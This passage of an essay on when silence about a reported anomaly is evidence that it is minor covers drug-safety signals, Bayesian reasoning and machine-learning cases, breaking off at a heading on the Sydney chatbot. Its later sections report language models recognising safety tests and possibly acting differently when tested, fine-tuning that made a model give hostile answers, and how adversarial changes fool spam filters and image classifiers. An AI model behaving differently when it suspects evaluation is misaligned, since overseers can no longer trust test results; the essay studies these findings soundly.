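The review is good evidence that critics had called many warnings false too soon. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because its list was not a sample of all warnings but a set of cases that critics had chosen to argue about, which were probably better known and more costly than most. A warning that everyone ignored and that later proved baseless would be unlikely to make the list, and even if it did, the rule about regulation would exclude it from the count.

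Hansen and Tickner had good grounds for refusing to call the unsettled cases false alarms, but those cases are not confirmed dangers either. The agency's other chapters can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, since most of them describe warnings that the editors chose because the harm was real.

### Drug-safety signals

Medicine comes closer to a proper count, because journals and regulators record suspected side effects before anyone knows whether the drug caused them. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) reviewed first reports that leading medical journals published in 1963. Of 47 anecdotal reports, he judged 35 (74 per cent) clearly correct.

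Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) got a very different result in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*. They followed up 63 suspected reactions from reports published in 1997 and found controlled studies that supported only three. But nobody had carried out a detailed evaluation of 52 of the 63. The confirmed share is 5 per cent if we count the unchecked reports as false, 27 per cent (3 of 11) if we leave them out, and 87 per cent if we count them all as correct.

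Regulators often act on a safety signal without published confirmation. Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, studied 603 potential signals that the American drug regulator listed between 2008 and 2019. Most of those it had finished assessing led to action, usually a change to the drug's label. For signals from 2014 and 2015, published research supported only about a third of the actions. The share of signals that led to action probably overestimates how many were real, while the share with published support probably underestimates it, because the regulator may have had unpublished evidence.

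### Choosing a comparison class

Any estimate of how often anomalies turn out to be real depends on the choice of past cases, and the available collections are biased in opposite directions. Histories of vindicated outsiders leave out people who were equally confident and isolated but wrong. If only one neglected anomaly in a thousand were real, a historian could still fill a book with real ones. Lists of errors and false alarms leave out anomalies that nobody checked, some of which may be real.

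The choice can matter more than the evidence in a particular case. Suppose a doctor reads a new report of a suspected side effect. She then learns of a small study whose result is five times as likely if the drug is to blame as if it is not. The table shows how sure she should be that the drug is to blame, depending on which earlier reports she uses to set her prior:

| Comparison class | Prior | After the small study |
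|---|---|---|
| Reports from 1997, with unchecked ones counted as false | 5% | 20% |
| Reports from 1997, checked ones only | 27% | 65% |
| Anecdotal reports from 1963 | 74% | 94% |

None of these classes is obviously right. Using the first means counting reports as refuted when nobody has researched them. The second is better only if the reports that researchers chose to check were typical, but they may have picked the most worrying ones. In the third, evidence had 18 years to accumulate, but the drugs were from an earlier generation, and their side effects may have been easier to spot.

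A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer examples. For an unexpected peak at a particle collider, the surprises on Dorigo's list are more relevant than his full table, which would give a prior of 6 in 14. But none of those surprises survived, and a prior of zero would mean that no evidence could ever change a physicist's mind. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard remedy, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If we treat all eight false claims on Dorigo's list as surprises, the rule gives a prior of 1 in 10. That is probably still too high for a typical peak, because Dorigo picked well-known claims and left out the many small peaks that physicists dismissed within a week.

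## When lack of response is evidence that an anomaly is minor

Once a reader has estimated the probability that an anomaly is important, she has to decide how much the lack of response should change that estimate. Silence is good evidence that an anomaly is minor only if people would probably have responded to an important one. If she starts with a 5 per cent probability that the anomaly is important, silence might cut it to less than 1 per cent, leave it almost unchanged or raise it to 7 per cent. In these calculations, an anomaly is "important" if it has serious consequences for science or for people, and "minor" if it comes from an error or has no such consequences.

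### Goldberg's five conditions

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analyses a common way of reasoning from silence in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). For example, if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, almost everyone would have heard, so a person who has heard nothing can be confident that it is still standing.

The same reasoning can mislead. In a 2022 newspaper essay, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall was real, but newspapers had given it little attention, so the fact that he hadn't heard about it was no evidence against it.

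The friend wrongly assumed what Goldberg calls coverage: that his community would discover such a fact, report it and get the report to him. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg considers sufficient for gaining knowledge in this way. Each of them failed in at least one of the cases from earlier sections:

| Condition | A case in which it failed |
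|---|---|
| Somebody is in a position to find out | Before 1956, nobody had set out to test whether the weak interaction conserves parity |
| Those people would detect the fact and report it | Chemists usually weighed nitrogen taken from air, so their samples all contained argon and agreed |
| Enough time has passed | NASA did not process the low ozone readings of October 1983 until the middle of 1984 |
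| Those people have reported nothing | Several people answered Rayleigh's 1892 letter privately, so a search of printed replies would miss them |
| A report would have reached the person making the inference | The Princeton group had not heard that Alpher and Herman predicted the microwave background |

Small doubts about several conditions add up. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of each of the following: someone can check an anomaly, that person would detect its importance and report it, there has been enough time, and the report would reach the reader. All four conditions then hold only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), so the reader would hear nothing about 34 per cent of important anomalies.

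Goldberg advises people to ask whether the facts are easy to observe, whether reporters are competent and able to publish, and whether people like themselves would come across the reports. He gives the example of a Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he has not seen them on Fox. A physicist who reads only the journals of her own field can make a similar mistake about work in another field.

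Textbooks often class arguments from ignorance as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, likewise accepts reasoning from ignorance when a person would have known if the claim had been false. Bertrand Russell's famous teapot, orbiting the sun and too small to see from Earth, fails this test. Nobody would have evidence of it whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. (People doubt the teapot because its prior is tiny.)

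In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) use Bayesian reasoning to show that under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a claim is evidence against it. One of their examples is a person who knows of no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous. If specialists have looked for reasons why an anomaly might be important and found none, that is some evidence that it is minor, but the lack of reasons shows very little if nobody has looked.

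### Do experts have to answer every objection?

Philosophers disagree about whether experts must answer an objection before other people can reasonably set it aside. The dispute goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that we can be confident in our beliefs only if others are free to challenge them.

In 2021 Ava Thomas Wright applied Mill's argument to the public's trust in science. Experts can judge the evidence directly, but most other people have to rely on them. To do that reasonably, Wright argued, people need assurance that the experts can answer any objection that might undermine the evidence. Since the public cannot tell which objections those are, nobody should censor even bad objections.

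In 2025, Hrishikesh Joshi went further, arguing that the public must see experts answer objections, including poor ones, or it loses its grounds for trusting them. Scientists need to see these answers too, because each is an expert only in a narrow subfield and has to trust colleagues about the rest.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that Joshi's argument proves too much. If people cannot tell a good objection from a bad one, they also cannot distinguish a good answer from an impressive evasion, so public answers would give them no better grounds for trust than silence did.

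This reply is too strong, because outsiders can judge some parts of an answer without following the technical argument. After the OPERA team reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, a separate detector in the same laboratory contradicted the result. A reader could see that this counted against OPERA without understanding either detector. Outsiders can also see whether someone who raised an objection later withdraws it.

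Levy does not think people need to see answers in any case. He adapts Goldberg's reasoning to say that if an objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. A person can rely on this if she is justified in believing three things:

- If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
- If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have done so.
- If expert opinion had changed, she would have heard.

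According to Levy, anyone justified in trusting the experts is already justified in believing that they address worthwhile objections and change their minds when they should. Such a person can dismiss an objection even if she knows that nobody has answered it. Whether she would have heard of a response also depends on how news travels.

For that reason he limits the argument to the broad outlines of subjects that matter to the public. Suppose someone claims in a video that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, rather than the accepted 2.5 to 4. Climate scientists might have adopted the new figures without any newspaper reporting it, so a viewer cannot dismiss the claim merely because she has not heard of the change. The same is true of a claim that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini happened in about 2500 BC rather than about 1600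 BC, because few people outside the field would hear about a new date.

Levy also accepts that a person may think she has coverage when she does not. Someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may have exactly the same thoughts as someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science. Philosophers disagree about how to judge the person who is mistaken. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying On Others*, discusses two patients whose doctors tell them they have a throat infection. One doctor tested carefully, while the other only pretended to test and guessed. Goldberg holds that the second patient's belief is unjustified even though she cannot detect the pretence. Gerken thinks there is more to be said for the opposite view than Goldberg allows. On either view, a reader who wrongly assumes coverage learns nothing about the anomaly from the lack of response, just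 as the second patient learns nothing about her throat from the doctor's guess.

### Levy's argument and obscure anomalies

Many of the anomalies in earlier sections were too obscure for Levy's argument to apply. No newspaper in 1892 would have reported that chemists had changed their minds about a difference of one part in a thousand in the weight of nitrogen. The same is true of Cox's electron counts in 1928 and the extra 3 kelvin of noise in the receivers at Bell Laboratories.

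A specialist is better placed, since she reads the journals and talks to colleagues, and may reasonably think she would have heard if opinion in her field had changed. An outsider could ask her, but would need some way to tell whether she was competent. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert "cognitive islands". These fields offer outsiders no test of expertise, and have no link to another field that does. Engineering is not a cognitive island, because anyone can see whether a bridge stays up. When a field is a cognitive island, an outsider cannot tell whether its members' silence about an anomaly reflects good or bad judgement.

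More generally, experts can be reliable without their silence being evidence that an anomaly is minor. Suppose that specialists meet 100 anomalies, of which five are important, and ignore them all on the assumption that they are minor. They are right 95 times out of 100, which most people would call reliable. But because they ignore important and minor anomalies alike, their silence about any one of them leaves the probability that it is important at 5 per cent.

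Levy could fairly answer that experts like these are not reliable in his sense, because their opinions do not respond to all the evidence. But then a good record of correct beliefs is not enough to show that experts are reliable. A reader also needs evidence that they investigate anomalies of this kind, since their textbooks could be almost entirely correct even if they did not.

Levy is also defending belief in a scientific consensus, but an anomaly can be important without threatening a consensus, as the moon's acceleration was. A person can therefore accept everything Levy says about trusting experts and still think somebody should investigate the anomaly.

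Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, describes coverage as a way to close an argument with very little exchange between the two sides, and so to justify dismissing surprising claims. Every anomaly is surprising, so people who report one are especially likely to be dismissed this way, which is fair to them only if the coverage is real.

### The calculation for silence

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the quality of coverage makes. The likelihood ratio for silence is:

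P(silence | important) / P(silence | minor)

The top line is the probability that nobody would have visibly responded by now if the anomaly were important, and the bottom line is the same probability if it were minor. A prior of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. The probabilities of silence in this table are illustrative guesses:

| Situation | Silence if important | Silence if minor | Ratio | Probability after silence |
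|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many specialists saw it and could check it cheaply | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.7% |
| Few people saw it | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 4.7% |
| Awkward to answer if true, easy to rebut if false | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.3% |

In the top row, the odds that the anomaly is important fall from 1 in 19 to 1 in 152, so the reader can be more than 99 per cent sure that it is minor. In the middle row, silence was very likely if the anomaly was minor, but nearly as likely if it was important. The reader learns almost nothing from the silence in that case, because the change in the odds depends on the ratio of those two probabilities.

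Publishing habits can produce the figures in the top row. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a scientist checks the anomaly. If the anomaly is important, the check confirms it and she publishes, so the chance of no published response is 0.1. If it is minor, she finds nothing unusual and publishes only two times in nine, because scientists get so little credit for null results. The chance of no published response is then 1 − 0.9 × 2/9, or 0.8.

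Leaving null results unpublished therefore makes silence more informative. If scientists published every check, silence would have a probability of 0.1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Readers would still be better off, because nine times out of ten they would see a published result. Currently, a reader who sees no response cannot tell whether several laboratories have looked for the effect and failed to find it or nobody has looked.

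She may also be unsure whether any specialist saw the report. If nobody did, silence is certain whether or not the anomaly is important. The next table keeps the other assumptions of the cheap check and changes only the chance that specialists saw the report:

| Chance that specialists saw it | Silence if important | Silence if minor | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.7% |
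| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 4.7% |

When specialists don't respond to a report of an anomaly, a 10 per cent chance that they missed the report makes the anomaly nearly twice as likely to be important as it would be if they had certainly seen it. If they probably missed the report, their lack of response is only weak evidence that the anomaly is minor, however easy it would have been to check.

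It is also easy to overestimate how much evidence many people's silence provides. Suppose one specialist's silence has a ratio of 0.95. If 100 specialists each considered the anomaly independently and stayed silent, the combined ratio would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is very strong evidence that the anomaly is minor. But if 99 of them stayed silent because they assumed someone else had checked, only one has judged the anomaly, and the ratio is still 0.95. The students in the smoke-filled room made this mistake when they took one another's calm for an informed opinion.

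### When silence makes an anomaly more likely to be important

When a serious anomaly would be awkward to answer, silence raises the probability that the anomaly is serious, because people would probably have spoken up if it were minor. For example, an outside researcher might report that a company's valve fails under pressure, when the company has thousands of test results. If the report is wrong, the company can publish them, protect its sales and end the matter in a week. If the report is right, anything the company publishes will either be false or make things worse. The company is therefore more likely to say nothing if the valve is faulty.

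Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, built a mathematical model of this kind of inference. In the model, a person who is asked about a claim wants others to believe one answer but may be reluctant to lie. If she believes that answer herself, she gives it. Otherwise, she lies when lying is safe and stays silent when it is risky. Her silence therefore suggests that the truth is unwelcome to her, but much less strongly if she may not know the answer.

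They tested the model on 325 British adults, who read eight short dialogues about a politician in an invented country. Officials had received a private report on the effects of a tax reform, and the politician ignored a question about it. The researchers varied three details. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament. The question was put either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street by a journalist. The questioner asked either whether the reform had made the country richer or whether it had increased the national debt.

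Participants became less confident that the reform had worked when the politician ignored the question about wealth, and more confident that it had made the debt worse when the politician ignored the question about debt. Both effects were larger for the minister than for the junior politician, and larger in parliament than in the street. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, knowledgeable and constrained the politicians were. The model's predictions from those estimates accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues.

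The experiment shows that people make sensible use of a speaker's motives, at least in a simple story, but not how often their conclusions are right in real life. The politician had heard the question and was plainly ignoring it, whereas a neglected paper is usually not addressed to anyone in particular. Nobody can infer much from a company's silence if it has never seen the report about its valve. A letter asking for its test results would make further silence more informative. But if the company's lawyers tell staff never to comment on such things, it is equally likely to stay silent in both cases, and the ratio returns to 1.

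Silence in conversation can also suggest agreement. Goldberg has argued elsewhere that a speaker is normally entitled to assume that a listener who does not object accepts what was said. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticises this view as out of touch with the actual world. For example, a junior employee who doesn't contradict her manager may disagree completely. An author who applies Goldberg's rule to her published anomaly may conclude that her colleagues accept it, while they conclude from the same silence that somebody has found it worthless.

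### Does longer silence count for more?

A century of silence looks like much stronger evidence than a year of it. It is stronger only if people respond to important anomalies faster than to minor ones. Suppose that in each year without a response, there is a fixed chance that one appears, which is *r* if the anomaly is important and *s* if it is minor. After *t* years of silence, the likelihood ratio is:

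((1 − r) / (1 − s))^t

The ratio falls every year if r is greater than s, stays at 1 if they are equal, and rises if s is greater, which means people rebut minor anomalies faster than they confirm important ones.

The table again starts from 5 per cent. Response speeds in the last column are the same as in the column headed "Important ones answered faster", but there is a 50 per cent chance that no specialist has seen or ever will see the report.

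| Years of silence | Important ones answered faster (r = 0.2, s = 0.1) | Same speed | Minor ones answered faster (r = 0.02, s = 0.05) | Possibly never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 5% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 5% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 5% | 20% | 5.0% |

The last column falls slightly and then rises back to its starting value. If specialists had seen the report, someone would almost certainly have responded within 50 years, even to a minor anomaly. After 50 years of silence, the best explanation is that no specialist saw the report, and in that case the silence is not evidence about the anomaly.

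It is also unrealistic to assume that the chance of a response is the same every year, because most papers get their attention early. If everyone who might respond has forgotten a report after five years, the probability in the column that falls fastest stops falling at 2.8 per cent, and another 45 years of silence don't lower it. Chemists had more than a century to follow up Cavendish's bubble, but Dewar doubted that anyone had done significant work on the question in that time. The number of years in which somebody was in a position to respond is a better measure than the age of the report.

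Researchers may also return to a neglected anomaly when a new instrument makes it easy to check or a new theory makes it interesting. If the anomaly is important, they should then respond quickly. A lack of response in the years after such a change is therefore stronger evidence than the earlier decades of neglect that the anomaly is minor.

### When a check is worth making

An anomaly that is probably minor may still deserve a check. The basic rule is to check when:

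probability that it is important × value of finding out > cost of the check

Suppose an engineer reports an odd vibration in a bridge. Many colleagues have seen her report and could easily have checked it, but none has responded, so the chance that the vibration is important is 0.7 per cent. An inspection costs $10,000. If the bridge is in danger, the inspection will reveal it in time to prevent a collapse that would cost $50 million. On average the inspection saves 0.007 × $50 million, or $350,000, which is 35 times what it costs.

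A laboratory puzzle might have a 7.3 per cent chance of being important, in which case solving it would be worth $100,000. A check again costs $10,000, but its average benefit is $7,300, so it is not worth making, even though this anomaly is about ten times as likely to be important as the vibration. Even when people are right that an anomaly is "probably nothing", it may still be worth checking.

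Few checks are as dependable as this inspection. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of finding a real fault, its average benefit would be half as large. A check's value also includes the benefit to everyone who gains from it, so a check can be worthwhile for a whole field but a poor use of one researcher's year. When people have more worthwhile checks than they can carry out, they should start with those that offer the most benefit for the resources required.

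One objection is that anybody can satisfy the rule by exaggerating the stakes. If someone says the collapse would cost $50 trillion, a $10,000 inspection looks worthwhile even at a probability of one in a billion. But inventing enormous stakes is much easier than producing evidence, so a claim supported only by its stakes deserves a very low prior. The inspector should also estimate the cost of a collapse herself, from the traffic on the bridge and the price of a new one. The objection is more serious when nobody can estimate the stakes independently, because then the answer depends mostly on a guess.

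Starting with a cheap test often helps. Suppose the full inspection costs $1 million and its average benefit is $350,000, so it is not worth making. For $500, an engineer can recalibrate the vibration sensor and take the reading again. If the bridge is in danger, the vibration will still be there. If the anomaly is minor, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will disappear. The vibration is therefore ten times as likely to persist if the bridge is in danger, and if it does persist, the probability of danger rises from 0.7 per cent to about 6 per cent. The average benefit of the full inspection is then about $3 million, and the city should pay for it.

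### Questions to ask about an ignored result

Readers can rarely put exact numbers on any of this, but they can usually find out enough to tell which of the situations above applies.

- **Who has seen it?** Citations, conference programmes and letters can show whether competent people knew about the result. If hardly any did, the silence should barely change her mind.
- **Could they have checked it, and how easily?** Silence counts for most when a check needed only equipment and data that many of them already had.
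- **Would they have published a check that found nothing?** If not, the silence may conceal several failed attempts, which is a reason to think the anomaly minor. She can write to likely laboratories and ask.
- **Who would gain by rebutting it?** If someone could easily have refuted the result and had a strong motive to do so, silence is a reason to take it more seriously.
- **For how many years was anyone in a position to respond?** Years in which the report was forgotten or the necessary instrument did not exist should not count.
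- **Did the silent readers make up their own minds?** They may each have assumed that another had looked into it.
- **Would a response have reached her?** It may be in another language, another field or a private letter.
- **What would a first test cost, and what is at stake?** The answer may justify a check even if every other answer suggests that the anomaly is minor.

An astronomer in 1950 could have asked these questions about Zwicky's work on the Coma cluster. She might have found Holmberg's objection, but he had relied on a judgement about what was plausible and had not repeated the measurement. She would have found little sign that many specialists had examined the discrepancy and dismissed it, so their silence should hardly have lowered her estimate of its importance. She could also have done a fairly easy first test by measuring nearby groups of galaxies.

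## Unexpected results in machine learning that were taken up late

Checking Zwicky's figure for the Coma cluster required time on a large telescope. In machine learning, where computers learn patterns from examples, researchers can often check an odd result on a computer they already own, but they have not always been quick to do so. The effect now called double descent was in print for 30 years before most of the field heard of it, while emergent misalignment had replications and a proposed explanation within four months.

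### Double descent

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting numbers in it, called parameters, until its predictions fit a set of examples. The real measure of success is the test error, the model's error on examples not used in training.

Textbooks split this error into two main parts, bias and variance. Bias comes from a model too simple to capture the pattern, and variance comes from a model so flexible that it also learns chance patterns in its training data. Adding parameters reduces bias but was expected to increase variance, so the test error should fall and then rise in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

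By then engineers were routinely training large neural networks until they had almost no training error, and the networks worked well. Belkin and colleagues showed how this could be consistent with the U-shaped error curve in textbooks. They trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features it combined to make a prediction. As the number of features grew, the test error fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, one for each image, where the model could only just fit its training data and did no better than guessing on new images. With more features the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum.

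The peak also appears in linear regression, where the effect of random errors in the data is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n examples and N parameters, the features are independent and follow a bell curve, and the errors have a variance of 1. When many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, the method picks the one with the smallest values. On average, the errors then add this much to the squared test error:

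N / (n − N − 1) if N is less than n − 1

n / (N − n − 1) if N is more than n + 1

For 100 examples, this gives:

| Parameters | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 parameters, only one setting fits all 100 examples, and it has to reproduce every error in them, even if that takes extreme values. With 1,000 parameters, the method can choose a fit with much less extreme values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the division into bias and variance was therefore sound, but that it was a mistake to expect variance to keep rising. The table leaves out bias, so it does not show that a larger model is always better.

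Belkin and colleagues thought that researchers might have overlooked the second descent for practical reasons. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used more flexible models nearly always added regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, which flattens the peak. In neural networks the peak is narrow, and engineers often stop training before it can appear. The peak also occurs only when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples multiplied by the number of categories. For ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in a thousand categories, that would be around a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had.

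Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that double descent had not been overlooked. In 1989 Vallet and two colleagues found the peak in error in experiments with artificial data. They varied the number of examples rather than the number of parameters, but the peak depends on the ratio between the two. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for certain settings, that performance improves on either side of the peak. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of 2018.

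The older papers were hard to find for anyone who did not know that specialists called the effect "peaking". *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes how it gained new attention under the name "double descent". Specialists also knew that regularization could remove the peak, so it was a nuisance they could fix. Interest grew when engineers wanted to know why their enormous models worked better than textbook theory predicted. The case resembles retrorecognition, except that physicists had explained the peak in simple models decades before most people saw a need for an explanation.

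The 30-year gap is also partly misleading, because the later result was broader. Loog and colleagues accept that Belkin's team went well beyond the early work by finding double descent in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees. The explanation is still incomplete. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can describe the peak rigorously in linear regression and similar models, but deep networks are more complicated.

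### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to work on spam filters in 2004, although many papers date it from work on images that appeared at the end of 2013.

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a sender could defeat such filters with a few changes. Misspelling the words with the highest weights and adding some that are typical of legitimate mail lowers the total, and people can still read the message. Researchers were working on defences before 2010 and held a workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference in 2007.

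Those filters were linear, meaning they only added up weights, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive method got only 0.025 per cent of the files past it, and they concluded that its nonlinearity protected it. But they had used an attack suited to linear models, which would probably have failed whether or not the detector was vulnerable. Biggio and his colleagues then calculated which changes would move a nonlinear model's output fastest, and fooled both neural networks and detectors of this type. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same approach to show that their first conclusion was wrong.

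*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reached a similar method by accident. The researchers wanted to know what image-recognition networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background. But the altered pictures looked the same as the originals, and many also fooled networks trained on different data.

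A tiny change can matter because a model adds up so many inputs. Take a linear model with 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and change every pixel by 0.01. If each change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by only 0.1, so an engineer who tested the model with random noise would have seen almost nothing wrong. Finding the weakness required searching for the worst case, which was routine for security researchers but not for image researchers.

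Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on defences and related questions in the two years before their review. The image results probably drew this attention because they were surprising. People expect spammers to cheat and can see how they have altered a message. With images, a celebrated technology failed on a picture that looked normal, and people could recognise the failure without knowing anything about security. Readers also drew too narrow a lesson from the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that many attributed them to a flaw in deep networks, even though linear models have the same problem.

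Biggio co-wrote one of the rival 2013 papers, so he has a personal interest in the history, but the dates of the spam research are not in doubt. His correction has had limited success, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits the 2013 image paper with the first observation. That is defensible only if the phenomenon means changes too small for a person to see, rather than any small change that defeats a classifier.

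### Models that remark on being tested

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing. Alex Albert, an engineer at the company, posted about an internal test in which his team hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of documents about programming, start-ups and careers. They then asked the model a question that only this sentence could answer. The model found the sentence and wrote that it seemed so out of place that someone might have inserted it as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

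Reactions ranged from delight to alarm. Entrepreneur quoted the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who called it "fairly terrifying". VentureBeat, which reprinted Albert's post, pointed out that the model could have learned about this common kind of test from its training data. Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar point in Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*. He said a person might well ask whether such an easy question was a test, so a model trained to imitate people might too.

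Russell's explanation is a good reason not to infer self-awareness from the remark. But if a model answers differently when a situation looks like a test, the test is a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere, whatever causes the difference. Albert concluded that the industry needed more realistic tests.

Researchers had described this problem before the remark. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, argued that a model might recognise a safety test from papers in its training data and pass it without being safe. To test one ability this would require, they trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, without any examples of their answers. Then they asked the models to reply as Pangolin. The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording, but often succeeded after training on 300 paraphrases,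 and larger models did better.

A year after Albert's post, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, published *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025), which measured how often a newer model mentioned a test in its written reasoning. The figure reached 33 per cent in one version of a test of whether the model would be honest about its abilities. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned a test at most 1 per cent of the time. Apollo warned against reading much into the low figure, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. It also cited earlier work by Laine and colleagues on whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, so the subject had received some attention during that year.

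Developers soon had practical reasons to measure whether models could tell they were being tested, which researchers now call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a technical report published that September, has a section on it. In October, Willison (2025) quoted the equivalent report for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not publish the full results of one group of tests because the model recognised them as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that by late 2026 researchers had observed evaluation awareness in both leading commercial models and freely downloadable ones, and that it was a recognised difficulty in interpreting safety tests.

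### Emergent misalignment, a result with a quick response

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had given a language model extra training on a narrow task, writing code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It was a clear anomaly, since no accepted theory predicted it.

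Other researchers responded almost at once. In June 2025, one group reproduced the effect in much smaller models, using bad medical advice and other harmful material instead of the code. The same month, researchers at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to a kind of villainous character, and suggested that the narrow training had strengthened these patterns, which could explain the effect.

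The effect is still not fully explained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, because a model goes wrong on some questions much more than others. They found that the model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict which questions those would be.

### What separates the quick responses from the slow ones

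| | Double descent | Adversarial examples | Evaluation awareness | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early report | 1989 | 2004 | March 2024 | February 2025 |
| Wider response | About 2019 | From 2014 | By March 2025 | By June 2025 |
| Visibility | Low, in specialist papers under another name | High in security, low elsewhere until 2013 | High, through a popular post | High |
| Cost of a check | Low in simple models, high in large networks | Low | Low for remarks, higher for what goes unsaid | Fairly low |
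| Theory available | Yes, for simple models, from 1990 | Yes, for linear models | A reason to expect it, from 2023 | None |
| Practical stakes | Low until engineers used very large models | High for spam filters, then for image recognition | High for safety testing | High for anyone who retrains models |

Visibility and practical stakes fit the order of the delays best. People responded once they had heard of a result and it affected something they were already using. A lack of theory does not account for the delays, since double descent took the longest to be taken up despite having a partial theory within a year or so, and emergent misalignment was taken up fastest without one. Cost explains the delays little better, because anyone with a computer could have reproduced the peak in linear regression in the 1990s.

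The dates of the results could explain the delays just as well. The later a result appeared, the faster researchers took it up, with delays falling from about 30 years to ten years, one year and then four months. Over that period, machine learning grew enormously, and researchers began to share papers and code online within days. Those changes alone could have produced much the same delays.

With only four cases, a good match is also easy to get by luck. There are 24 ways to put four things in order, so a factor that had nothing to do with the delays would still have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly. With four independent factors to try, the chance that at least one does so is about 16 per cent:

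1 − (23/24)⁴ ≈ 0.16

Even that is generous, because whoever rated the results in the table already knew how long each one took to be taken up. The delays also depend on where one starts counting. If we count from the 2013 image paper, adversarial examples were taken up with almost no delay.

All four results also became well known, so they cannot show what usually happens to an unexpected result in machine learning. A fairer test would be to collect every surprising result from one large conference, have people rate each one's visibility, cost, theory and stakes before they know what happens next, and check ten years later which ones anyone has followed up.

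## Warnings about AI systems and how they were received

Double descent did no harm while most researchers were unaware of it. A warning about an AI product is more urgent, because people may already be using the product. It is also harder for outsiders to assess, because the company selling it usually holds the data. In November 2022 a user complained to Microsoft about a chatbot that insulted people. Microsoft launched a new version 76 days later, and one of its executives then said nobody had complained.

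### Sydney

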